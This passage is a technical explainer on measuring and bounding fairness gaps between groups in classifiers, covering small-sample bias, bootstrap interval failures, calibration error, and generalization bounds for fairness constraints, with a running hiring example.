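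An auditor can estimate the second term, which depends only on sampling error. For a rate, σ_k² is approximately Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k. Lum and colleagues correct the measured variance by subtracting the average of these values and replacing any negative result with zero. William Cochran introduced the same formula in 1954 for combining experiments, and medical researchers use it to measure how much results vary between trials.

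With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so the correction amounts to subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap. For the employer, the corrected gap is √(6² − 4.4²) ≈ 4.1 points.

Lum and colleagues tested the correction on 100 groups containing about 5,000 people in total. When every group had 50 members and a true accuracy of 80%, the formula gives an average measured variance of 0.0032, which is a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points between groups with identical true accuracy. When group sizes ranged from 10 to 90 with the same average, the bias was about 40% greater, because the smallest groups contribute most of it. The corrected estimates were centred on the true value in both cases, and also when true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%.

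Replacing negative corrected estimates with zero brings back some of the upward bias. With 100 equal groups this is only about 6% of the original bias, but with two it is about half, so an auditor who plans to average or compare estimates should keep the negative ones. The formula Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k also underestimates the sampling variance. On average it gives 1 − 1/n_k of the true value, which is 10% too low for a group of 10. For a group of one it always gives zero, so the correction removes nothing where the noise is greatest. Dividing by n_k − 1 instead of n_k corrects the underestimate for groups of two or more.

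### Why bootstrap intervals failed

An estimate of disparity also needs a margin of error, and many auditors get one from the bootstrap. They draw n people at random, with replacement, from the n people sampled from a group, recompute the measure, and repeat this hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Lum and colleagues applied this to 1,000 simulated datasets in each of four scenarios and counted how often the interval contained the true variance between groups.

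| Scenario (100 groups) | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups truly performed equally, the ordinary interval missed the truth every time, and subtracting the sampling variance did not help.

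The bootstrap adds a second round of sampling error. Suppose a group's true accuracy is 80% and its accuracy in a sample of 50 is 74%. The difference of 6 points is the first round. The resamples come from people for whom the accuracy is 74%, so a resample might give 70% or 78%, which is the second round. Lum and colleagues show that the total variance of a resampled rate is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

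or nearly twice the usual sampling variance. The correction removes one round, so the resampled estimates are centred roughly one sampling variance above the truth. With 100 groups they also lie close together, and an interval that covers 95% of them does not reach down to the true value.

The double-corrected estimator subtracts the variance of both rounds from each resample's result. Its intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of datasets, close to or above the intended 95%.

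A simpler version of the problem affects the absolute gap between two groups. Suppose the employer's sample shows selection rates of 30% and 29%. Nearly all the resampled absolute gaps are above zero, so the bootstrap interval, which runs from about 0.15 to 10.7 percentage points, excludes zero. An auditor who concludes from this that there is a disparity would reach the same conclusion for almost any data. The bootstrap interval for the signed gap does not have this defect.

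Lum and colleagues also applied their method to the Adult dataset, which contains income records for 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and tested it on the rest. Only 0.9% of the test records, about 130 people, were in the American Indian and Eskimo group, and 0.1%, about 15 people, were in the oldest age group. The true positive rate uses only the high earners among them. The uncorrected bootstrap intervals for the variance of true positive rates excluded zero both across racial groups and across age groups, which would normally count as strong evidence of disparity. The double-corrected intervals both included zero. Because the smallest groups have so few people, the data are consistent with equal true positive rates but also with substantial differences.

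### Calibration error in small groups

Some systems output a risk score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The score is calibrated if 30% of people who score 0.3 turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other score. To measure calibration error, analysts usually sort people into bins by score, compare each bin's average score with its share of positives, and average the absolute differences. Each difference includes sampling error, and taking absolute values stops the errors from cancelling.

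Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for everyone, its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the analyst uses 15 equal bins. A group of 15,000 people has about 1,000 in each bin and an average measured calibration error of about 1 percentage point. A group of 150 has about 10 in each bin and an average measured error of about 10 percentage points. An auditor comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that the model's calibration error is ten times larger for the smaller one.

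In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) tested several measures of calibration error on simulated data, using one perfectly calibrated model and one badly calibrated model. The standard measures were too high in small samples, especially for the perfectly calibrated model, just as absolute gaps are overestimated most when there is no real gap. Petersen and colleagues then combined two earlier remedies, one that subtracts an estimate of the sampling variance, as Lum and colleagues' correction does, and one that adjusts the number of bins to the data. The combined measure was the least biased of those they tested.

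Small samples do not inflate every measure. Petersen and colleagues mainly use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate positive people from negative ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive person has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A sample's AUROC equals the true value on average, whatever the sample size, because it involves no absolute values or squares. The absolute difference between two groups' AUROCs does involve an absolute value, so it is biased upward like any other absolute gap.

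Petersen and colleagues then used the new measure on a model that predicts depression from national registry data. The test set had about 160,000 people, and they analysed only groups of at least 2,000. Some groups were clearly better calibrated than others, and the poorly calibrated ones tended to be small. Part of this pattern may still come from group size, because they took their figures from bootstrap resamples, and resampling puts back the sampling variance that the correction removes. With 15 bins and risks near one half, this alone could make a perfectly calibrated group of 2,000 show an error of about 4 points.

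### Newer corrections and current software

Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, propose a different remedy, cross-prior smoothing. The auditor adds a number λ of imaginary people to the small group, with the same mix of correct and incorrect predictions as everyone outside it. If λ is 20, the employer adds 20 imaginary people to group B and counts 6 of them (30%) as selected. B's rate becomes (24 + 6)/(100 + 20), or 25%, and the gap falls from 6 points to 5. To test the method, they drew samples of 5 to 150 people from each of ten groups in two public datasets, a million times for each size. For all 15 measures they tried, the smoothed figures were closer than the raw ones to the whole group's true figures.

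Smoothing makes each group's rate more accurate on average, but it also shrinks the gap. For a selection rate, it multiplies the difference between the group and everyone else by n/(n + λ), whether that difference is real or noise. With n = 20 people and λ = 20, a real gap of 10 points becomes 5 on average. If the auditor has no data on the group, the smoothed gap is zero. In Briscoe and colleagues' example of this case, from the COMPAS criminal-risk data, the smoothed estimate gives Black defendants the other groups' reoffending rate, 31%, when the true figure is 42%. They present this as a good approximation because it is better than having no estimate or assuming that all four outcomes are equally likely, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the group differs from the others.

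Common software has been slower to change. Lum and colleagues noted in 2022 that Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit that Microsoft started, summarised many groups by their highest and lowest values and gave no measure of uncertainty. Fairlearn's *v0.10.0* release notes record the addition of bootstrapping, and piwheels' *fairlearn* page dates that release to December 2023. Fairlearn's user guide, *Confidence Interval Estimation*, describes a plain bootstrap, which computes the difference between groups on each resample and reports percentiles of the results, without subtracting anything for sampling error. The guide's example has 18 people in two groups, with selection rates of 71% and 45%. Even with no true gap, two groups of that size would show one of about 19 points on average. The guide warns that small groups are noisy and that overlapping intervals do not prove equality, but it doesn't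 mention the upward bias. The changes listed in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, released in June 2026, do not include a correction for it.

Other packages have added bootstrap intervals. The R package in *Fairmetrics* (2025) computes them for differences and ratios, and the toolkit in EquiBoots' *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation* computes them for disparities between groups. NHS England's *fairness utils*, which builds on Fairlearn, includes "bias-corrected and accelerated" intervals. Despite its name, this method only chooses different percentiles of the same resampled values, so it cannot reach the truth if all of those values are above it, as they can be for the variance of many equal groups. An auditor using any of these tools can avoid most of the exaggeration by resampling the signed gap between two groups named in advance. For a summary of many groups, the auditor has to code Lum and colleagues'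 subtraction, which takes a few lines.

### Could a correction hide real harm?

A correction that shrinks measured gaps could lead an organisation to overlook real harm, especially to small groups, which are often already disadvantaged. In the employer's case, with 100 members of group B, the corrected gap is zero whenever the measured gap is below 4.4 points. If the true gap is 6 points, the corrected gap is zero in about a third of samples with 100 members of B, and in about 60% of samples with 20. A corrected gap of zero from a small group is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

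Reporting the uncorrected figure doesn't help protect the group, though, because it is nearly always above zero, with or without harm. After the subtraction, the squared gap is also correct on average, provided that auditors keep the negative values. Over many audits of tools with a true gap of 6 points, it averages 36. The objection applies more to cross-prior smoothing, because its estimates are too small on average when the gap is real.

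Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, simulated classifiers with the same error rate in two groups and found that small samples could make the estimated bias much too large or much too small. They note that an audit could wrongly find a model biased against the majority, and that "correcting" the model would then harm the minority. They also describe a study that concluded its student-performance models were not biased against any group because AUROCs differed by at most 0.033. The study included 831 white students, 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students and 4 Native American students. With only 4 students in a group, a small difference is as likely to be due to chance as a large one.

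For a small group, it matters more what the organisation does when the data are inconclusive. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, compare two rules, neither of which depends on inflating the estimate. The "optimist" rule accepts a model for a group unless the data show that it is not good enough, and the "pessimist" rule accepts it only if the data show that it is. Suppose the tool finds 14 of the 20 people in group B who would do the job well, a true positive rate of 70%, and the employer requires at least 65%. At the 95% level used in the paper, the data rule out only rates below 53% or above 87%, so the optimist would accept the tool and the pessimist would not. Himmelreich and colleagues note that the optimist's rule may tempt an organisation to "look the other way" and collect no more data, since more data can only reveal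 a problem. The pessimist's rule gives the organisation a reason to collect more.

Even with more data, a corrected variance would not identify which groups are worse off, because it summarises all the groups in one number. If 39 groups have a true positive rate of 80% and one has a rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 4.7 points, which looks modest. Lum and colleagues warn that small measured disparities do not guarantee that a system is fair. Petersen and colleagues prefer to report each group's result with its own confidence interval and let someone who knows the field decide which differences matter.

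## Gaps measured on the training data

The margins of error so far apply to a classifier finished before the rows were drawn. Developers also measure gaps on the training rows, partly because labelled data are scarce and partly because many fairness methods work by shrinking the training gap. Training uses those rows to choose the classifier, so the earlier margins don't apply. A valid margin has to allow for every classifier that training might have produced, or for how strongly the finished classifier depends on its training data.

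### Choosing and measuring on the same rows

Suppose the employer's developers use the 2,100 applicants to choose among 1,000 candidate tools, each with a population gap of 6 points. The standard error of each measured gap is 4.4 points, so each candidate has about a 9% chance of showing a gap of zero or less. If the candidates' sampling errors are independent, about 90 candidates will show such a gap. If the developers pick the candidate whose measured gap is closest to zero, they will report almost no gap, but the tool's population gap will still be 6 points.

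Hoeffding's bound holds for any one candidate named in advance, so the chance of an error above 13.9 points is at most 5%. It fails for the chosen candidate because the developer's choice depended on the errors. In the proof, the gap is a sum of independent terms, one for each row. When the developer also uses those rows to choose the classifier, replacing one applicant can change the classifier and therefore the predictions for everyone else, so the terms are no longer independent.

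### A margin for every candidate at once

The simplest repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M candidates, the chance that any of their gaps is off by more than t is at most M times the limit for one. Setting that total equal to δ gives

t = √( ln(2M/δ) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) / 2 )

This is the earlier formula with M inside the logarithm. For the employer's 2,100 applicants and 95% confidence, the margins are:

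| Candidate classifiers | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 points |
| 1,000 | 23.6 points |
| 1 million | 30.3 points |
| 1 billion | 35.8 points |

Uniform convergence is a guarantee that holds for every classifier in a family simultaneously. It covers the chosen classifier however the developer chose it, provided the list of candidates existed before anyone saw the data. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on that number only through a logarithm. To bring the margin for a million candidates back to 13.9 points, the employer would need 4.7 times as many people in each group.

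The union bound is too loose to be useful for the families that learning algorithms search. A scoring rule with ten weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, is one of 2^320 possible rules, so the formula gives a margin of 109 points, which is larger than any possible gap. Yet a rule with ten weights has little room to overfit 2,100 rows. The margin is so large because the union bound counts every rule separately, even though most of them differ only in distant decimal places and select exactly the same applicants.

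### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its predictions, so rules that select the same people count as one. To calculate it, we toss a fair coin for each of the n training rows and find the classifier in the family with the highest score, which is the number of heads it selects minus the number of tails it selects, divided by n. The complexity is the average of these highest scores over many rounds of tossing. A single fixed classifier scores zero on average. A family that can produce any pattern of selections scores one half, because it can select all the heads, which are half the rows on average, and none of the tails. The coin tosses are unrelated to the applicants, so a high score shows that the family can fit noise.

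Agarwal and colleagues use this measure to prove a guarantee for their search, which looks for the most accurate classifier whose training gaps are within a tolerance. They require the family's complexity to be at most C/√n for some constant C, a rate that they say holds for the vast majority of classifier families. (They also allow slower rates, which give a weaker guarantee.) For demographic parity, they widen the tolerance for group a by

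C′ × (1/√n_a + 1/√n), where C′ is at least 2C + 2 + √(ln(4/δ)/2)

With high probability, the search then returns a classifier whose error rate exceeds that of the best classifier satisfying the constraints by a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Each group's selection rate in the population differs from the overall rate by at most the allowed level plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n_a. For equalized odds, n_a becomes the number of training rows with a given group and outcome.

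Accuracy therefore depends on the size of the whole sample, while the reliability of a measured fairness gap depends on the number of people used to compute each group's rate. For the employer, 1/√n is 0.022 for all 2,100 applicants, 0.10 for the 100 in group B, and 0.22 for the 20 in group B who would do the job well. Adding applicants from group A would make the tool more accurate but would not make B's measured rates more reliable.

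The theorem's constants are too large to give a usable margin here. Even for a family with no flexibility, where C is zero, C′ must be at least 3.7 for 95% confidence with two groups, so the extra tolerance for group B would be at least 3.7 × 0.122, or 45 points. Agarwal and colleagues instead tried tolerances from 0.1 to 10 points on datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, and measured the resulting classifiers on a held-out quarter of each dataset. Their method generally matched or beat the alternatives. The theorem explains how the error shrinks as the cell grows, but the evidence that the error was small came from held-out data.

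### Bounds based on mutual information

Rademacher complexity depends on the family of classifiers but not on how the learning algorithm chooses from it, so the penalty is the same for an algorithm that barely uses its data as for one that searches exhaustively. Mutual information, described earlier, reflects this difference because it measures how much the classifier depends on its training rows. When the algorithm chooses among a million candidates, mutual information is at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

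Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, use it to limit how much larger the parity gap is on new data than on the training data, on average over training sets. In its simplest form, for given group sizes, the limit is

√( (n/2) × (1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))² × I )

where I is the mutual information between the model and the groups and features of its training rows. Adding 2 to each count avoids division by zero. The true outcomes do not appear because demographic parity does not use them. The group sizes enter through a version of their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smaller group when the groups are very unequal. For a given n, the limit is lowest when the groups are the same size. For the employer, it is 33 points if the model contains one nat of information about its data.

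The proof first bounds how far replacing one row can move the measured gap. Replacing a member of A with a member of B changes both groups' averages, so the bound is 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2). The Efron–Stein inequality, which limits the variance of a function by its sensitivity to each input, then gives a variance of at most n/4 times the square of this bound. A standard inequality relating averages to information completes the proof. The variance step is loose because it treats all 2,100 rows as able to move the gap as much as a member of B can, although only 100 rows belong to B. Hoeffding's bound for a fixed classifier applies the larger amount only to those 100.

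Estimating the information in a neural network's many weights is rarely practical, so Laakom and colleagues also derive a bound they can compute. They draw 2n rows in pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which row goes into the training set. If training overfits, the gap tends to be smaller on the half used for training, so the difference between the two halves' gaps carries information about the coin tosses. The bound depends on how much information this one number carries about a single toss. In their experiments, the bound stayed above the measured overfitting and rose and fell with it.

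Calculating the bound takes a lot of computation. Each point on the paper's graphs required training 1,050 models, with 50 random splits for each of 21 draws of 2n rows. The calculation also requires n labelled rows that each model did not train on, and an auditor who has those rows can measure the held-out gap directly. The bound is therefore more useful for studying why training methods overfit than for certifying a particular tool.

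### The gap of a fresh sample

Laakom and colleagues compare the training gap with the "fairness-population risk", which they define as the average absolute gap that the model would show on fresh samples of the same size as the training set. This risk differs from the population gap because absolute gaps are biased upward. If the employer's tool selects 30% of both groups, the population gap is zero, but the risk is 3.7 points. The two agree only as the sample becomes very large.

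For a tool fixed in advance, the gaps measured on the training sample and on a fresh sample of the same size have the same upward bias, so the difference between their averages is zero. Both samples would show, on average, 3.7 points of disparity that does not exist in the population. A generalization error of zero means a second audit of the same size would give the same figure on average, whether or not that figure is right.

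The definition does err on the safe side, because the average absolute gap of fresh samples cannot be smaller than the population gap, apart from a slight shrinkage caused by adding 2 to each count. The training gap plus the bound is therefore at least as large as the population gap on average over many training sets. This does not guarantee that it will be for the one model an employer has trained.

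### Fairness overfitting on COMPAS

Laakom and colleagues tested for overfitting on the COMPAS criminal-risk data, with gender as the protected attribute. They compared ordinary neural network training, which only minimises prediction errors, with three methods that add a fairness penalty. One of these, DiffDP, penalises the measured parity gap, and the other two penalise statistical dependence between the predictions and gender.

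All four methods showed a larger gap on new data than on the training data, and the difference was greatest with the fewest training rows. Some penalties reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, in some cases to twice its level under ordinary training. A likely reason is that a penalty on the training gap reduces whatever disparity appears in the training rows, including the part due to chance, which does not carry over to new people.

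A model can have a larger generalization error than another and still have a smaller gap on new data. Suppose ordinary training gives a gap of 10 points on the training rows and 12 on new ones, while a penalised model has gaps of 1 and 5. The penalised model's generalization error is 4 points instead of 2, but its gap on new data is less than half as large. An organisation choosing between the two should compare their gaps on new data.

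The test gaps also help to separate overfitting from a disparity that the method leaves in place. If a gap does not shrink as the training set grows, overfitting is probably not the main cause. With DiffDP, the gap on new data fell from 5.6 points with 250 training rows to 2.6 points with 2,500. With HSIC, another penalty, it stayed at about 10 points. On the Adult census data, DiffDP's gap by gender was between 3.7 and 3.9 points whether the training set had 7,500 rows or 20,000.

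Part of DiffDP's improvement on COMPAS may come from the test set, which grew along with the training set. When yes-or-no predictions select 50% of people in each of two equal-sized groups, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of 5.0 points with 250 test rows and 1.6 points with 2,500. A gap between average scores would be less noisy, but the 5.6 points measured for the smallest training set is still weak evidence of a real disparity.

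### PAC-Bayes bounds

Two papers from 2026 limit the population gap itself. In the earlier one, from February, Bastian and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a weighted collection of classifiers. Before seeing the data, the developer gives every classifier in the family a weight, called the prior. Training shifts the weights to produce a posterior. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the two sets of weights, so training that moves them only slightly costs little. In the simplest version, which extends an earlier result by Oneto and colleagues, the population gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

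sample gap + √( (KL + ln(4√n_A/δ)) / (2n_A) ) + √( (KL + ln(4√n_B/δ)) / (2n_B) )

Suppose the employer's developers start with equal weights on a million candidates. If training puts all the weight on one candidate, KL is 13.8 and the two added terms give a margin of 39 points at 95% confidence. If it leaves equal weights on 1,000 candidates, KL is 6.9 and the margin is 32 points. If it leaves the weights unchanged, the margin is 23 points. The union bound gave 30 points for the same million candidates, so PAC-Bayes is not always tighter. But it also works for infinite families, and its margin is smaller when training stays close to the prior.

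Bastian and colleagues improve on this formula with an inequality that adapts to the rates, as Bernstein's does. They subtract a lower limit on one group's rate from an upper limit on the other's. When training changes nothing, this gives an upper limit of 24 points on the employer's population gap, compared with 29 from the simpler formula.

These two bounds apply to a randomised classifier, which draws one member of the collection for each prediction. Bastian and colleagues give an example where its parity gap can mislead. One member selects everyone in group A and nobody in group B, the other does the opposite, and each has half the weight. The randomised classifier has a parity gap of zero, while each member has a gap of 100 points. If the employer draws a new member for every applicant, both groups have an even chance of selection, but if it draws once and keeps the result, it selects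 nobody from one group. The guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues is also for a randomised classifier, so the same caution applies.

Most organisations want one fixed classifier, so Bastian and colleagues extend the bound to a weighted vote among simple rules, such as whether an applicant's age is above some threshold. They tested both versions on public datasets, setting the thresholds without looking at the data. They judged the bounds tight in every case except the fixed vote on MEPS, a medical-spending survey with more features than the other datasets. Laakom and colleagues had criticised Oneto and colleagues' bound as impossible to compute in realistic settings. Bastian and colleagues did compute it, but for votes among simple rules, which are very different from the deep networks Laakom and colleagues had in mind.

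### Transferring a parity gap to the population

Zamani and colleagues, writing in November 2026, assume a limit κ on the mutual information between the model and the groups and features in its training rows. If p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population, the average absolute difference between the training gap and the population gap is then at most

(1/p_A + 1/p_B) × √( (κ + ln 2) / (2n) )

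This is nearly the same as Laakom and colleagues' formula with the group sizes written as shares of n. The extra ln 2 appears because Zamani and colleagues limit the size of the error in either direction, while Laakom and colleagues limit only an average difference, in which errors can cancel. Zamani and colleagues also calculate the training gap with the true population shares. Using the sample's own group counts, as an auditor normally would, adds another error term.

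When the developers fix the tool in advance, κ is zero, but the employer's limit is still 28 points, while the actual average error is about 3.5 points. With κ at one nat, the limit is 44 points, and the employer would need about 165,000 applicants to lower the limit to 5 points.

The theorem is more useful for tracking repeated use of the same data. If developers update a model several times, κ is the sum of the information each update reveals, given everything revealed before it. This total covers any saved version they choose later, provided they also count the validation scores they looked at. Zamani and colleagues do not measure κ for a real training run, so a developer who wants to rely on the theorem has to find an upper limit on κ some other way.

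Some fairness methods try to make a model reveal little about people's groups, and Zamani and colleagues treat how much it reveals as a separate quantity. Revealing little does not ensure that the training gap is close to the population gap, because a model can reveal nothing about which applicants are in group B and still memorise their other features.

### How the bounds compare

| Bound | What it requires | Can an auditor compute it? | Rows needed when the smaller group's share is p |
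|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | A list of candidates fixed before the data | Yes | Proportional to 1/p |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A family of limited Rademacher complexity | Yes if C is known, but the result is usually very loose | Proportional to 1/p |
| Laakom and colleagues | Only that the rows are independent draws | Only with spare labelled rows and many retrained models | Proportional to 1/p² |
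| Bastian and colleagues | Prior weights fixed before the data | Yes, for votes among simple rules | Proportional to 1/p |
| Zamani and colleagues | A limit on mutual information | Only if someone can establish the limit | Proportional to 1/p² |

The last column holds the margin, the family's complexity and the information terms constant. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, 1/p² is 100 times as large as 1/p.

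A small group needs a larger total sample, but the square in the 1/p² formulas, where p is the group's share of the rows, comes from the method of proof. Zamani and colleagues argue that the dependence on group size "is not an artifact of information theory", because a small group's average puts a large weight on each member. A row contributes up to 1/p to that average if it belongs to the group and nothing otherwise, so a proof based on the range of the contribution produces 1/p². But only a share p of the rows contribute, so the variance is at most 1/p. Bastian and colleagues avoid the square by bounding each group's rate separately with that group's own rows. A developer who used the 1/p² formulas to plan data collection could greatly overestimate the number of people needed when one group is rare.

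### Models that fit every training label

Equalized odds gaps measured on the training data are uninformative if the model predicts every training label correctly. Such a model selects all the positive people in each group and none of the negative ones, so every group has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, and both gaps are zero. Among new applicants, the same model might find 70% of the good candidates in group A and 50% in group B.

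Demographic parity behaves differently. If a model fits every label, the share of each group it selects equals the share that is truly positive. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B would do the job well, the training parity gap is 10 points. A developer would see this gap, and a fairness penalty could still act on it.

Large neural networks often have enough adjustable weights to fit all their training labels (overparameterization). Uniform convergence gives no useful guarantee for them. A family that can fit any labels on n rows has a Rademacher complexity of one half, so the constant C in Agarwal and colleagues' assumption must be at least √n/2. The extra tolerance for any group is then more than √(n/n_a), which is at least 100 percentage points.

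*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) examines how model size affects MinDiff, a training procedure in TensorFlow's Responsible AI Toolkit that penalises differences between groups to promote equal opportunity. MinDiff improved fairness in smaller models. In models large enough to reach zero training loss, the groups no longer differed on the training data, so there was nothing to penalise. The paper calls this an "illusion of fairness". Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones without MinDiff, but smaller models could have lower error with MinDiff and within given limits on unfairness.

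Other fairness penalties had similar problems in experiments. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), networks appeared fair during training but not on the test set, and adding constraints sometimes made the test gap worse. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), reviewing similar evidence, notes that stronger constraints reduce accuracy further without much improving fairness on new data. Even a constraint that reduced one gap on the test set could widen another. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, a penalty made results more equal between men and women by making them less equal across age groups.

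The 2021 experiments also included optimising the fairness measure on a holdout set. This did not produce fair results on the test set either, partly because the networks overfitted the holdout set too. Any rows an algorithm uses to adjust a model are training data, even if developers call them a holdout set.

Some overparameterized models have stayed fair on new data. *Equal Improvability* (2022) reports that a five-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on the German Credit data, met its fairness constraint about as well on test data as in training. But that paper's criterion compares how easily rejected members of each group could win acceptance by improving their features. It does not use the true outcomes, so a model cannot satisfy it just by fitting the labels, and the fairness penalty stays active.

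*Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) is closer to the problem because it uses equal opportunity. A two-layer network trained on 70% of 6,172 COMPAS records, with a constraint on true positive rates, brought the rates for Black and white defendants into line on the training data and substantially reduced the gap on the test data. The constraint had a training gap to close, so the network had not already fitted every label. Reoffending is hard to predict, and defendants with nearly identical records often have different outcomes, so few models of that size could fit every label. A zero training gap is a danger mainly where a model can memorise its training labels, and a developer can check the training error before trusting a training gap in error rates.

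## Training a classifier so that its gap stays small on new data

A classifier can meet a fairness constraint by fitting chance patterns in the training data, so it may violate the constraint on new people. Some methods set aside part of the data and use it to control the gap. Others train on all the data but impose a stricter limit on the gap than the organisation needs. Most of these methods reduce accuracy somewhat, and some give much stronger guarantees than others.

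### Fitting on one half and correcting on the other

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, split the training rows in two. They use one half to search for the most accurate classifier whose equalized odds gaps are within a tolerance, and the other half to fit a correction to its decisions. The correction consists of four probabilities: for each of the two groups, the chance of selecting someone the classifier selected and the chance of selecting someone it rejected.

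Suppose the tool finds 70% of the good candidates in group A and 50% in group B, and wrongly selects 10% of the other applicants in both groups. The correction could keep a random 70% of the tool's selections in group A and select a random 1 in 30 of the people it rejected. Group A's true positive rate would fall to 50%, its false positive rate would stay at 10%, and nothing would change for group B. This closes the gap by making the tool worse for group A. If 20% of group A would do the job well, the group's error rate would rise from 14% to 18%. Randomly selecting some of B's rejected applicants would find more of its good candidates, but would also select far more applicants who wouldn't do the job well.

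The correction has four numbers to fit, however many weights the classifier has, and the rows used to fit it had no influence on the classifier. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the population gap after correction is at most

C × √( ln(1/δ) / (n × P) )

where C is a constant and P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. The formula contains no term for the flexibility of the family of classifiers. Without the correction, flexibility can matter. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which the search alone produces, at least half the time, a population gap that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. The guarantee on accuracy still depends on the family's flexibility, with or without the correction.

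Small cells remain a problem. Half of the employer's data contains only about 10 good candidates from group B, so a gap in true positive rates measured on that half has a margin of error of about 29 points.

Woodworth and colleagues show that training an ordinary classifier and correcting it afterwards, the simpler method Hardt and colleagues proposed, can produce a much less accurate classifier than necessary. In a version of their example, half of all people are truly positive. Group membership matches the true outcome for 95% of people, and one other feature matches it for 90%. Among people with the same outcome, group membership and the other feature are unrelated. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier uses group membership alone and has an error rate of 5%. The correction uses only the prediction and the group, which are now identical, so it can remove the gap between groups only by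 ignoring both, which raises the error rate to 50%. A classifier that used the other feature would have had no gap and an error rate of 10%.

This is why the search includes a fairness constraint. Woodworth and colleagues prove that correcting a classifier to remove a gap of g adds at most g to its error rate, so a classifier that starts with a 4-point gap loses at most 4 points of accuracy.

The example also depends on the classifier discarding information. A classifier that outputs probabilities would give different scores to people with different values of the other feature, and the correction could use those scores. Hardt and colleagues had already shown that correcting afterwards loses nothing when the scores are the true probabilities. Correcting afterwards can still fail when the family of classifiers is too restricted to produce those probabilities, for example if a linear rule may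 use only a few features.

Finding the most accurate constrained classifier exactly takes too much computation for almost any useful family of classifiers, so developers have to approximate it. The approximation weakens the guarantee on accuracy but not the one on fairness, because the correction works on any classifier.

### Setting the penalties on separate data

Many fairness methods give each constraint a penalty weight and train the classifier to minimise its error plus the weighted violations. When the classifier violates a constraint, the algorithm raises that constraint's weight. This is a game between one player that adjusts the classifier and another that adjusts the weights. In Agarwal and colleagues' method, both players use the same rows of data.

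*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) treats training as a game between two players, one fitting the classifier to training data and the other measuring fairness violations on validation data. If a network memorises its training rows, the gap disappears there but not on the validation rows, so the weights on the fairness constraints keep rising.

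The validation rows affect the classifier only through the weights, one per constraint. In the simplest version of the theory, Cotter and colleagues round these weights to a grid. Each grid point gives one classifier that depends only on the training rows, so the validation rows only determine which classifier is picked from a finite list fixed in advance. A union bound over this list gives a margin that depends on the number of constraints and not on the flexibility of the classifier.

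With four constraints, 2,055 validation rows and a cell that holds a tenth of them, the formula gives a margin of roughly 100 points, which is too wide to use as a certificate. The margin also covers only the difference between the violations on validation rows and those in the population, and the violations on validation rows could themselves be large.

Cotter and colleagues tested simplified algorithms that have no guarantee. They compared giving both players the whole training set with giving each player half of it, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows the test results for their Algorithm 3. The worst violation is the amount by which the most-violated constraint exceeds its limit. A negative number means the classifier met every constraint by some margin.

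| Dataset | Model | Error, same rows | Worst violation, same rows | Error, separate rows | Worst violation, separate rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Linear | 17.3% | 2.2 points | 19.9% | −0.8 points |
| Business Entity Resolution | Lattice | 22.2% | 7.3 points | 22.1% | 7.2 points |
| Adult | Neural network | 15.6% | 1.1 points | 16.9% | 0.5 points |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 35.3% | 3.8 points | 37.8% | 0.4 points |

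On COMPAS, the constraint was that no group's true positive rate should be more than 5% above the overall rate. A network trained without it had a worst violation of 0.4 points on its training rows and 4.6 points on the test set. The constraint therefore had almost nothing to correct when enforced on the training rows, and it reduced the test violation only to 3.8 points. Enforcing it on rows separate from those used to fit the network reduced the test violation to 0.4 points but raised the error rate by 2.5 points. Part of that increase comes from fitting the network to half as many people. Its error rate was 15.4% on those people and 37.8% on the test set.

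Using separate validation rows gave no clear gain on Business Entity Resolution, a private Google dataset for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The classifier had to meet 19 constraints, including a true positive rate of at least 95% in each of 16 countries. Algorithm 3 did not meet them even on the validation rows, where its worst violation was 4.0 points. Another variant, Algorithm 4, almost met them on those rows, with a worst violation of 0.3 points, but its worst violation on the test set was 4.1 points, about the same as without separate rows. The worst of 19 noisy violations also tends to look large by chance, as does the gap between the highest and lowest of many groups.

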